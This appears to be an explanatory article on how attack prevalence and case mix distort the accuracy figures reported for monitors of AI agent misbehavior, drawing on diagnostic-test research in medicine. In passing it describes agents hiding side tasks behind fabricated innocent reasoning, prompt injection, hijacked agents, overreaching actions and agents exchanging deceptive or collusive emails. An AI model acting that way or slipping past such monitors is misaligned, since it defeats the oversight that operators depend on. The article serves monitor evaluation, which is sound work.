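# How attack prevalence and case mix distort the reported accuracy of AI agent misbehavior monitors

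## What does an agent monitor do, and what do its accuracy figures measure?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file, send an email or make a payment. The result of each call goes back to the model, which then chooses the next one. Some of these calls do harm, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons: an agent may overstep what the user authorized while trying to help, misjudge what a command will affect, obey instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own.

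A monitor is a second program, often a language model, that reads what an agent does and flags whatever looks like misbehavior. Developers test monitors on collections of harmful and harmless cases and publish the results as percentages. Those percentages change with the share of cases that are attacks and with which attacks and harmless cases the testers pick, even when the monitor stays the same. Medical researchers have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests since the 1970s.

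### What a monitor reads, and when it acts

The full record of a session holds the user's requests, the agent's tool calls, their results and often the reasoning text that the model wrote along the way. Many monitors get only part of this. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. As a result, if the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. When the engineers included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on their test of overreaching actions. When they gave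 it tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An accuracy figure therefore describes a monitor together with the input it was given.

Other monitors do read the agent's reasoning. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) gave 22 language models a task and another model's solution to it, sometimes with the reasoning attached, and asked whether the solution contained misbehavior. A monitor that reads reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look innocent but whose notes reveal a plan, while one that reads actions can catch misbehavior even when the notes look innocent.

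Monitors also differ in when they act. A blocking monitor judges each action before it runs. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another. Auto mode works similarly, and escalates to the human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

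The alternative is offline monitoring, the subject of *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. An offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers examine what it flags, so an attack it catches may already have done harm. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study this setting in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, and note that their detection rates count hijacked sessions that an audit finds later, not harm prevented. Detection rates also depend on the stage at which testers count detections. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its offline monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human, and later filters can discard some of them.

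### One table and the figures in it

Suppose testers run a monitor on 1,000 sessions, half of them attacks, and get these invented counts:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 400 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 450 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 450 (true negatives) | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

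- Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags: 400/500, or 80%. Medicine calls it sensitivity. The other 20% is the miss rate, or false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags: 50/500, or 10%. The other 90% is specificity.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to a real attack: 400/450, or 89%. The medical name is positive predictive value.
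- Accuracy is the share of all sessions that the monitor got right: 850/1,000, or 85%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80), or 0.84. It leaves out the true negatives altogether.

Laboratory medicine uses all of these calculations except F1, for instance in *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays*.

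Recall and the false positive rate each use only one column of the table, so they do not depend on how many attacks the testers included. Precision uses one row and accuracy uses the whole table, so both combine the columns and depend on the share of attacks. For example, a monitor that never flags anything has 50% accuracy on this test, but would have 99% accuracy on a test with ten attacks in 1,000 sessions.

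The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, here 80%/10% = 8. A flag multiplies the odds that a session is an attack by this ratio. In the table, those odds are 500 to 500 before any flag and 400 to 50, or 8 to 1, among flagged sessions.

### Scores and thresholds

Many monitors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. In one experiment in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), for example, language models rated each of 50 agent sessions from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certain harm).

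Seven sessions scored on such a scale might include three attacks, with scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless sessions, with scores of 7, 5, 2 and 1. Flagging every session that scores 4 or higher catches all three attacks but also flags two harmless sessions. Raising the threshold to 6 catches two attacks and flags one harmless session. Raising it to 8 catches one attack and flags no harmless sessions. Which threshold is best depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

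AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, with ties counting half. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The attack with a 9 scores higher in all four of its pairs, the one with a 7 scores higher in three and ties in one, and the one with a 4 scores higher in two. The total is 9.5 out of 12, so the AUROC is 0.79. It would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Medical researchers use the same measure to judge risk models, as in *Externally validated models for first diagnosis and risk of progression*, on knee osteoarthritis. AUROC measures only ranking, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still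 run at a badly chosen threshold.

In practice, the scores of attacks and harmless sessions overlap. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and dataset. Depending on the combination, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were on safe sessions, and the scores of true and false alarms overlapped so much that no cutoff separated them.

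A developer can also shift the balance by rewording the monitor's instructions. The first stage of auto mode's classifier is instructed to err on the side of blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions. A second stage then reasons carefully about whatever the first one flagged. With both stages running, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, among their 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). A miss rate is therefore of little use without the corresponding false positive rate.

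### Where the test cases come from

Real misbehavior is hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a live session, and a person or a later check has to catch it. The 17% above therefore comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

So testers mostly create the harmful sessions themselves. One method is to give an agent a secret side task. In 25 of the 50 sessions in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, the agent planned its side task in a hidden scratchpad and displayed fabricated innocent reasoning. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, plants an attacker's instructions in tool results and records what real models do next. Testers can also have a language model write the whole session. AgentDrift, one of the two datasets that Abbasi and colleagues used, contains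 12,536 such sessions, including 5,536 successful hijacks. To test auto mode, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions.

The harmless class can come from real use. Anthropic took 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. Public collections include *SWE-chat* (2026), with almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who opted in, and *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), with 635,886 sessions gathered from GitHub. Real sessions are more varied than generated ones, but unless someone checks them for misbehavior, any that the monitor catches is counted as a false positive. Generated sets avoid this problem and let testers add hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble attacks. AgentDrift has 1,500 hard negatives and 4,000 plainly benign sessions. Yang and colleagues matched the classes most closely, pairing each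 of 1,505 misbehaving solutions with a benign solution to the same task.

Every test also needs a reference standard, a method for deciding whether a case was truly harmful. AgentDojo automatically checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Yang and colleagues required two experts to agree on the label for cases in which a model games its instructions. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but drops the ambiguous cases, which are probably the ones that monitors find hardest.

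None of this is meant to produce a realistic share of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors. In test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. Whether the attacks themselves are realistic is a separate question. GovAI recommends that companies make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones, since detection rates are informative only if they are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks and warns against reading it as the miss rate on real traffic.

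### What counts as one case

A false positive rate of 0.4% per tool call can produce a much higher rate per session. Richards and colleagues counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. If a classifier with that error rate checked every call, and its errors were independent, about 17% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.996^45.6) would contain at least one false block. Over twenty such sessions, a user would have a 97% chance of encountering at least one.

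Those assumptions are too pessimistic for auto mode, which does not send file reads and edits inside the project to the classifier. Shell commands make up 37.4% of the calls in AgentLogs, about 17 per session. If only they reached the classifier, the per-session figure would be nearer 7%, and lower still if false alarms cluster in a few sessions. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that a team at the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so this is not a false positive rate, but it shows how much a per-session figure can differ from a per-call one. Anthropic points out that a false block makes the agent retry once, and that a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem if each false block ended the session.

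When one flagged step is enough to flag a whole session, recall also tends to rise with the size of the unit. A monitor that catches half of all harmful calls would catch seven in eight sessions that contain three of them, again assuming independence. Both effects appear in heart scans. *Diagnostic accuracy of prospectively gated, 128‐slice or greater CTCA*, a review of CT scans of the heart's arteries, reported 91% sensitivity and 96% specificity per segment of artery. Per patient, sensitivity was 100%, but specificity was only 79% because a single false mark is enough to make a healthy patient test positive.

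The share of harmful cases also depends on the unit counted. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in simulations. Of the 2,583 emails the agents exchanged, 12.6% were deceptive, manipulative, collusive or threatening. At least one such email appeared in 74.7% of the individual agent runs and in all 20 simulations.

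For some units of analysis, the number of harmless cases is not well defined. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence* could compute specificity per patient but not per aneurysm, since the number of places without an aneurysm is arbitrary. A tester who counts "incidents" in an agent's log has the same problem. Researchers also define "session" differently. Richards and colleagues use it for one execution of the agent, while others use it for a whole conversation made up of several executions.

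### Changing how many, and changing which

With the unit fixed, the table can show the two distortions separately. The first appears when only the prevalence changes, which is the share of cases that are truly attacks. If 400 of the 500 attacks are replaced with harmless sessions of the same kinds as before, the test has 100 attacks and 900 harmless sessions. The monitor flags 80 of the attacks and 90 of the harmless sessions. Recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 10%, but precision drops from 89% to 47%.

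A change in case mix can also alter the figures, even if half of the sessions are still attacks. In the test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless sessions, 100 of the harmless sessions might be hard negatives, such as one in which an administrator really did ask the agent to delete old accounts. If the monitor flagged 30 of these and 20 of the 400 routine sessions, its false positive rate would be 10%. With 400 hard negatives and 100 routine sessions, the same monitor would flag 120 and 5, which would raise its false positive rate to 25% and lower its precision to 76%. Similarly, replacing crude attacks with subtle ones would lower recall. In medicine, this is called a spectrum effect.

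Anyone who has a monitor's recall and false positive rate can calculate the 47%. Calculating the 25% requires separate counts for hard negatives and routine sessions, which a table of totals does not contain.

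## Why are most alerts false when misbehavior is rare?

Precision depends on three numbers: the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. A share π of all sessions are attacks and the monitor flags a share r of them, so true alerts make up πr of all sessions. The other 1 − π are harmless, and the monitor flags a share f of those, which adds (1 − π)f false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

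precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. True alerts as a share of all traffic, πr, cannot exceed the attack prevalence π, so when attacks are rare this share is tiny however good the monitor is. False alerts come from benign traffic, which is almost all of the traffic.

Suppose a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% reads 10,000 sessions:

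| Prevalence | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, true alerts fall 500-fold while false alerts only double.

The same calculation is easier in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, r/f, which is 18 for this monitor. At 50% prevalence, odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1. At 0.1%, odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999, or about 1 to 56. The flag is equally informative in both settings, but the odds before the flag are much lower in the second. The absence of a flag also lowers the odds. At 0.1% prevalence, only about one unflagged session in 9,500 is an attack, compared with one in 1,000 sessions overall.

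### How low the false positive rate has to be

Solving the formula for f gives the false positive rate that a monitor needs for a target precision p:

f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

At 0.1% prevalence, a monitor with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alerts to be true, roughly 55 times lower than the 5% above. For 90% of its alerts to be true, the false positive rate must be 0.01%. At 2% prevalence, a false positive rate of 1.8% is enough for half of the alerts to be true.

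Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the monitor caught every attack, its precision at 0.1% prevalence would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would almost double precision, to 3.5%. Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%, testers would need to run about 3,300 harmless sessions without a flag.

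Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought this argument to computer security, applying it to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a positive result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so only 0.002% of the records belong to an intrusion. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. The site's security officer might be able to handle 100 false alarms a day, but then at most two of the 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still care about the alarms.

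When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close. Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions, but they fit AI agents well. With 45.6 calls per session, as in AgentLogs, one harmful call per 1,000 coding sessions would make about 0.002% of calls harmful, the same as Axelsson's figure. Axelsson concluded that developers should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect, rather than the number of harmless events.

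### Which measures change with prevalence

If the case mix stays fixed, AUROC does not change with prevalence, because it is computed from recall and the false positive rate, which do not change either. F1 does change because it includes precision. For the monitor in the table, it falls from 0.92 to 0.77, 0.41 and 0.03 as attacks become rarer. Accuracy rises from 92.5% to 95.0%, because it is an average of recall and specificity weighted by class size, and this monitor does slightly better on harmless sessions than on attacks.

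Accuracy can also stay the same by coincidence when prevalence changes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares a classifier's results on ten positives and ten negatives with its results on five positives and fifteen negatives. Precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33, but accuracy stays at 0.6 only because recall and specificity are both 0.6.

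A useless monitor can have a respectable F1. If a monitor flags everything, its recall is 100% and its precision equals the prevalence, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.67 on a balanced test and 0.04 at 2% prevalence. On the most attack-heavy test set in Abbasi and colleagues' audit, which was 86.3% attacks, it would be 0.93. An F1 of 0.90 could therefore be impressive or worse than flagging everything, depending on the test set.

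The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also depends on prevalence. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a monitor that guesses at random gets an area roughly equal to the prevalence. *CODE-II* (2025), a paper on a dataset of heart recordings, notes that an area of 0.60 is 12 times better than chance if 5% of cases are positive, but only 1.2 times better if half are.

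### Precision at a chosen prevalence

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose calculating precision-based measures at a reference prevalence. They multiply false positives by the reference ratio of harmless cases to attacks, divided by the same ratio in the test. For example, the monitor described earlier, with 400 true positives and 50 false positives on a balanced test, has a precision of 89%. At 2% prevalence there are 49 harmless sessions per attack instead of one, so each false positive counts 49 times and precision falls to 400/(400 + 49 × 50), or 14%.

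Prevalence-weighted average precision repeats this calculation at every threshold and averages the results, weighting each by the recall gained since the previous threshold. In the earlier example of seven sessions (attacks scored 9, 7 and 4, harmless sessions scored 7, 5, 2 and 1), each attack adds a third of the recall, so the precision values at thresholds of 9, 7 and 4 count equally. On the test set, those values are 100%, 67% and 60%, which average to 0.76. At 2% prevalence, they are 100%, 5% and 4%, which average to 0.36.

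Nearly all of that 0.36 comes from the first threshold, where none of the four harmless sessions scored 9. Four sessions are far too few to show that harmless sessions never score that high. At low prevalence, the measure depends heavily on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, so a test needs many harmless cases to estimate the measure well.

An older method is to discard test cases at random until the set has the desired prevalence. On a credit card fraud dataset, Siblini and colleagues found that the average result from 1,000 such random subsets nearly matched the result of their formula, which needs no sampling and uses all of the data. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks to reach 2% prevalence, the uncertainty interval for one detector was about 2.5 times as wide as with weighting.

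The reference prevalence also affects which model looks best. On four datasets with under 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that using a reference of 50% produced model rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary AUPRC. For a model about to be deployed, they suggest using the lowest prevalence the developer expects, to anticipate the worst case.

### Are precision-recall curves better for rare events?

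Many machine learning papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC whenever positives are rare, often citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, who simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same in both cases. But at a point where one classifier found 500 of the positives, it raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, and this drop is visible on the precision-recall curve.

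Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested programs that look for microRNA genes, which encode small regulatory molecules. On a test set of 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, the best program depended on the measure used. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the rarity of positives is the wrong reason to choose between the two metrics. They prove that AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive case's score in turn. AUPRC uses a similar average but divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that score above that threshold. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for more.

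For example, suppose a monitor ranks ten sessions and the two attacks come second and fourth. The AUROC is 0.81 and the average precision is 0.50. Swapping the first and second sessions moves an attack above a benign session, and so does swapping the third and fourth, so either swap raises AUROC to 0.88. Average precision rises to 0.75 with the first swap but only to 0.58 with the second.

Which swap is more valuable depends on how the team uses the monitor. If reviewers can only read the top session, they catch an attack with the first swap and nothing without it. If they read the top three, the first swap changes nothing, while the second lets them catch both attacks. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when misses do more harm than false positives, or when no particular use is planned. They recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses and fairness between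 groups is not a concern.

The fairness condition comes from another of their proofs, which shows that when one group has far fewer positives than another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group with more positives. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC favored the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. A developer who tuned a monitor this way on mixed traffic could similarly neglect a type of agent that rarely misbehaves.

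McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. The claim still appears, for instance in *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases. The proofs seem to refute it as a general rule, but they don't refute Saito and Rehmsmeier's narrower point that precision is easier to interpret than a false positive rate when someone has to deal with the alerts. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes the related point that when there are many negatives, many extra false positives may barely change AUROC.

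But a precision-recall curve from a balanced test shows precision at 50% prevalence, which doesn't help a team whose agents rarely misbehave. Neither the area under this curve nor the area under the ROC curve describes the workload at the threshold the team will use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes this point about software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus. To predict that workload, the team needs the recall and false positive rate at its own threshold and an estimate of prevalence.

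### PreAct-Bench and its 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is one of the few tests of AI monitors to report precision at a prevalence other than the test's own. It tests whether a monitor can predict misconduct. A language model wrote pairs of plans for the same task, one honest and one with a hidden aim, and the monitor is shown only the steps before anything overtly unethical. In one plan, a professor standardizes grading for a large course and introduces a final review of all grades. In the steps withheld from the monitor, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models predicted this.

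The benchmark is balanced, but the paper recalculates precision at 8% prevalence with the formula above. In its example, eight of 100 queries are malicious, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The detector flags about seven malicious queries and nine harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct.

The 8% is the approximate share of malicious requests in collections of real chatbot conversations. It describes what users ask for, while the benchmark is about what AI agents do. A footnote says that the rate of malicious requests differs from the rate of agent misbehavior, but calls the 8% the closest available proxy. An agent can misbehave on an innocent request and refuse a malicious one, so there is little reason to expect the two rates to match.

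Even at 8%, the ranking of monitors changes:

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced test | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 32% | 45% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 of the four, but at 8% prevalence about two-thirds of its flags would be false and its F1 would be about 0.50, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.4. The smaller Gemma3-4B flagged nearly everything in four of the five subject areas, which was enough for an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced test. Its precision in those areas was 8%, the same as the prevalence.

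The paper defines a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. No monitor in the main comparison met both conditions, although Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came close and GPT-5.4 met both on the academic plans.

GPT-5.4 scored 100% because it flagged no honest plans. The test included about 1,000 honest plans, so the model's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, precision would be at least 95% at 8% prevalence, but could be as low as 19% at 0.1% prevalence. For Gemma3-27B, the published figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 6, so its precision at 0.1% prevalence would be around 0.6%. These estimates assume that real cases resemble the benchmark's, in which every honest plan has an unethical counterpart.

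Abbasi and colleagues apply the same formula to detectors of hijacked agents. At 2% prevalence, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has a precision of only 7.6%.

### When a low precision is tolerable

A precision of 1.8% may be acceptable if false alerts are quick to review and missed attacks do serious harm. At 0.1% prevalence, the monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate raises about 56 false alerts for every true one. Investigating the alerts is worthwhile if catching one attack justifies reviewing all 57, which takes roughly nine and a half hours at ten minutes each. That time is well spent if the agent could delete a company's production database, but not if the worst it could do is send a badly worded email.

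Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the cost curve, which plots a classifier's expected cost for different combinations of prevalence and error costs. In one of their examples, positives are about ten times rarer than negatives, and a miss costs about ten times as much as a false alarm. The two ratios cancel, so the classifier is at the same point on the curve as with balanced classes and equal costs. A fixed requirement such as PreAct-Bench's 70% doesn't account for error costs.

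The harm from a false alert depends on what the alert triggers. A false block in Claude Code's auto mode usually makes the agent retry once, whereas shutting down a session could lose the user hours of work. A monitor with low precision can also serve as a low-compute filter for a more careful check. At 0.1% prevalence, the monitor above would send about 5% of sessions to the second check, and 1.8% of those would be attacks. If the second check had the same error rates, precision would rise to about 24% and recall would fall to 81%. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic because a harmless session that triggers one will often trigger the other.

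Even when every alert is worth reviewing, there may not be enough reviewers. At 10,000 sessions a day and 0.1% prevalence, the monitor on its own would raise about 510 alerts a day, which would take about 85 hours to review. Two full-time reviewers would have to leave most of them unread, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

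## Why do recall and false positive rate change with the cases chosen?

The precision formula is reliable only if the attacks and harmless sessions in real use are the same kinds as in the test. Otherwise, recall and the false positive rate change along with the prevalence.

Medical researchers noticed the problem when promising tests performed worse than expected. One was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumors release. An early study found the protein in 35 of 36 patients with colorectal cancer, but in wider use the test missed many early cancers and was often positive in people with other diseases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the explanation to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who argued that studies can misrepresent a test by including too narrow a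 range of people with and without the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote of a "spectrum" of patients, and other researchers later coined the term "spectrum bias".

### Recall as a weighted average

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant attacks, such as emailing a password file to a stranger, and 40% of subtle ones, such as adding one extra recipient to a routine report. If 80% of the attacks in a test are blatant, the monitor's recall is

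0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

If only 20% of the attacks in real use are blatant, its recall there is

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 40% = 51%

Overall recall is the average of the recall on each kind of attack, weighted by that kind's share of all attacks. The 33-point drop is the change in the share of blatant attacks (60 points) multiplied by the gap in recall between the two kinds (55 points). If either were zero, overall recall would stay the same.

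The false positive rate also depends on the mix of cases. If the monitor flags 1% of routine sessions and 20% of hard negatives, its overall rate is about 2% when 5% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, and 10.5% when half of them are. If 27% are hard negatives, as in AgentDrift, the rate is about 6%.

Harder attacks lower recall and harder benign cases raise the false positive rate, so together they reduce the likelihood ratio (recall divided by false positive rate) more than either does alone. The ratio is 43 in a test with 80% blatant attacks and 5% hard negatives, but only 4.9 in a deployment with 20% blatant attacks and 50% hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, a developer relying on the test results would expect 47% precision but get 9%.

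The 84% alone is a poor guide to recall in this deployment. It could come from a monitor that catches every blatant attack and 20% of the subtle ones, or from one that catches 80% of the blatant attacks and every subtle one. If 20% of attacks are blatant, the first monitor would have a recall of 36% and the second 96%.

Recall, or sensitivity, can change with the cases chosen even if a test perfectly measures what it is meant to measure. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, use the example of rheumatoid factor, an antibody that about 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have. A flawless test for the antibody would detect only these people, so its sensitivity for the disease would be about 80%. But in juvenile arthritis, patients who fall ill at an older age are more likely to have the antibody, so sensitivity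 would be lower in a group of younger patients.

### How the threshold affects easy and hard cases

The recall on each kind of attack depends on the threshold. Suppose the monitor gives each session a score, and that scores for each kind of session follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages in this table were chosen to give roughly the rates above at a threshold of 6:

| Kind of session | Average score | Flagged at threshold 5 | Flagged at threshold 6 | Flagged at threshold 7 |
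| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant attack | 7.6 | 99.5% | 95% | 73% |
| Subtle attack | 5.75 | 77% | 40% | 11% |
| Hard negative | 5.15 | 56% | 20% | 3% |
| Routine session | 3.7 | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |

Most blatant attacks score well above the threshold of 6, while the average subtle attack scores just below it. A little noise in the score therefore often changes whether the monitor flags a subtle attack, but rarely changes whether it flags a blatant one.

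Recall differs between blatant and subtle attacks by 22 points at a threshold of 5 and by 62 points at a threshold of 7. In this example, raising the threshold because misbehavior is rare also makes recall depend more on the mix of attacks.

AUROC depends on the case mix even though it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session, so the mix determines how much each type of pair counts. Ranking a subtle attack above a hard negative is much harder than ranking a blatant attack above a routine session. With the scores in the table, AUROC is 0.98 for the test mix and 0.83 for the deployment mix.

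The choice of harmless cases may have had a similar effect in studies of presepsin, a blood marker for sepsis. In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, the pooled AUROC was 0.90 in six trials that included healthy controls and 0.85 in four trials in which every control had an inflammatory illness without an infection. The meta-analysis describes the two results as similar and does not test whether the difference is significant.

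### The same medical test in different patients

*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff et al., 2021) gives the clearest demonstration because it changes only which samples count. It uses 856 blood samples from a study of residents of Tirschenreuth, Germany, and weights the results to represent all 4,185 participants. The reference standard was whether a sample could neutralize a harmless virus carrying the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein. The paper then removes the 241 samples with borderline neutralization values and recalculates each antibody test's accuracy on the remaining 615.

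| Antibody test | Sensitivity on all samples | Sensitivity without borderline samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| In-house test (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche, spike | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Removing borderline samples cut the YHLO test's miss rate from 14.7% to 4.1%, and the two Roche tests swapped first and second place. Specificity rose by less than 0.3 points for all four tests, probably because most people without neutralizing antibodies are far from the cutoff. Einhauser and colleagues chose in advance which range to remove and ran the comparison only once. The results without borderline samples were close to the manufacturers' figures, and the tests licensed earliest generally improved the most. Early in the pandemic, developers had mainly tested blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and blood stored from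 before the pandemic.

Developers of agent monitors can make a similar change unintentionally, for instance by keeping only cases that experts agree on, as Yang and colleagues did for some of theirs.

Case mix can also differ between real populations. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists examined stomach tissue under a microscope for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and a DNA test served as the reference standard. Almost everyone in both groups was infected (98% and 93%), but the pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese participants (96%) and only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66%).

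The same experienced pathologists examined samples from both countries, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. It is more likely that the Mozambicans had fewer bacteria. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. The infections the pathologists missed have no severity grade, so the study can't show directly that they were mild. The laboratories also ran the DNA test differently in the two countries, but if the Mozambican version missed some infections, the pathologists' true sensitivity there was probably even lower than 66%.

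Both classes differed in a French study of the Pap smear, a test for abnormal cells in the cervix. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analyzed 1,781 women. Some had come for routine screening, and others had been referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear. All had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal.

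| Setting | Women | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive smear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

Applying the clinic's figures to routine screening would overstate how often the smear detects disease and understate how often it correctly gives healthy people a negative result. At the screening prevalence, those figures give a precision (the share of positive results that are correct) of about 12%, when the true value is about 40%. So borrowed figures can make precision look too low as well as too high.

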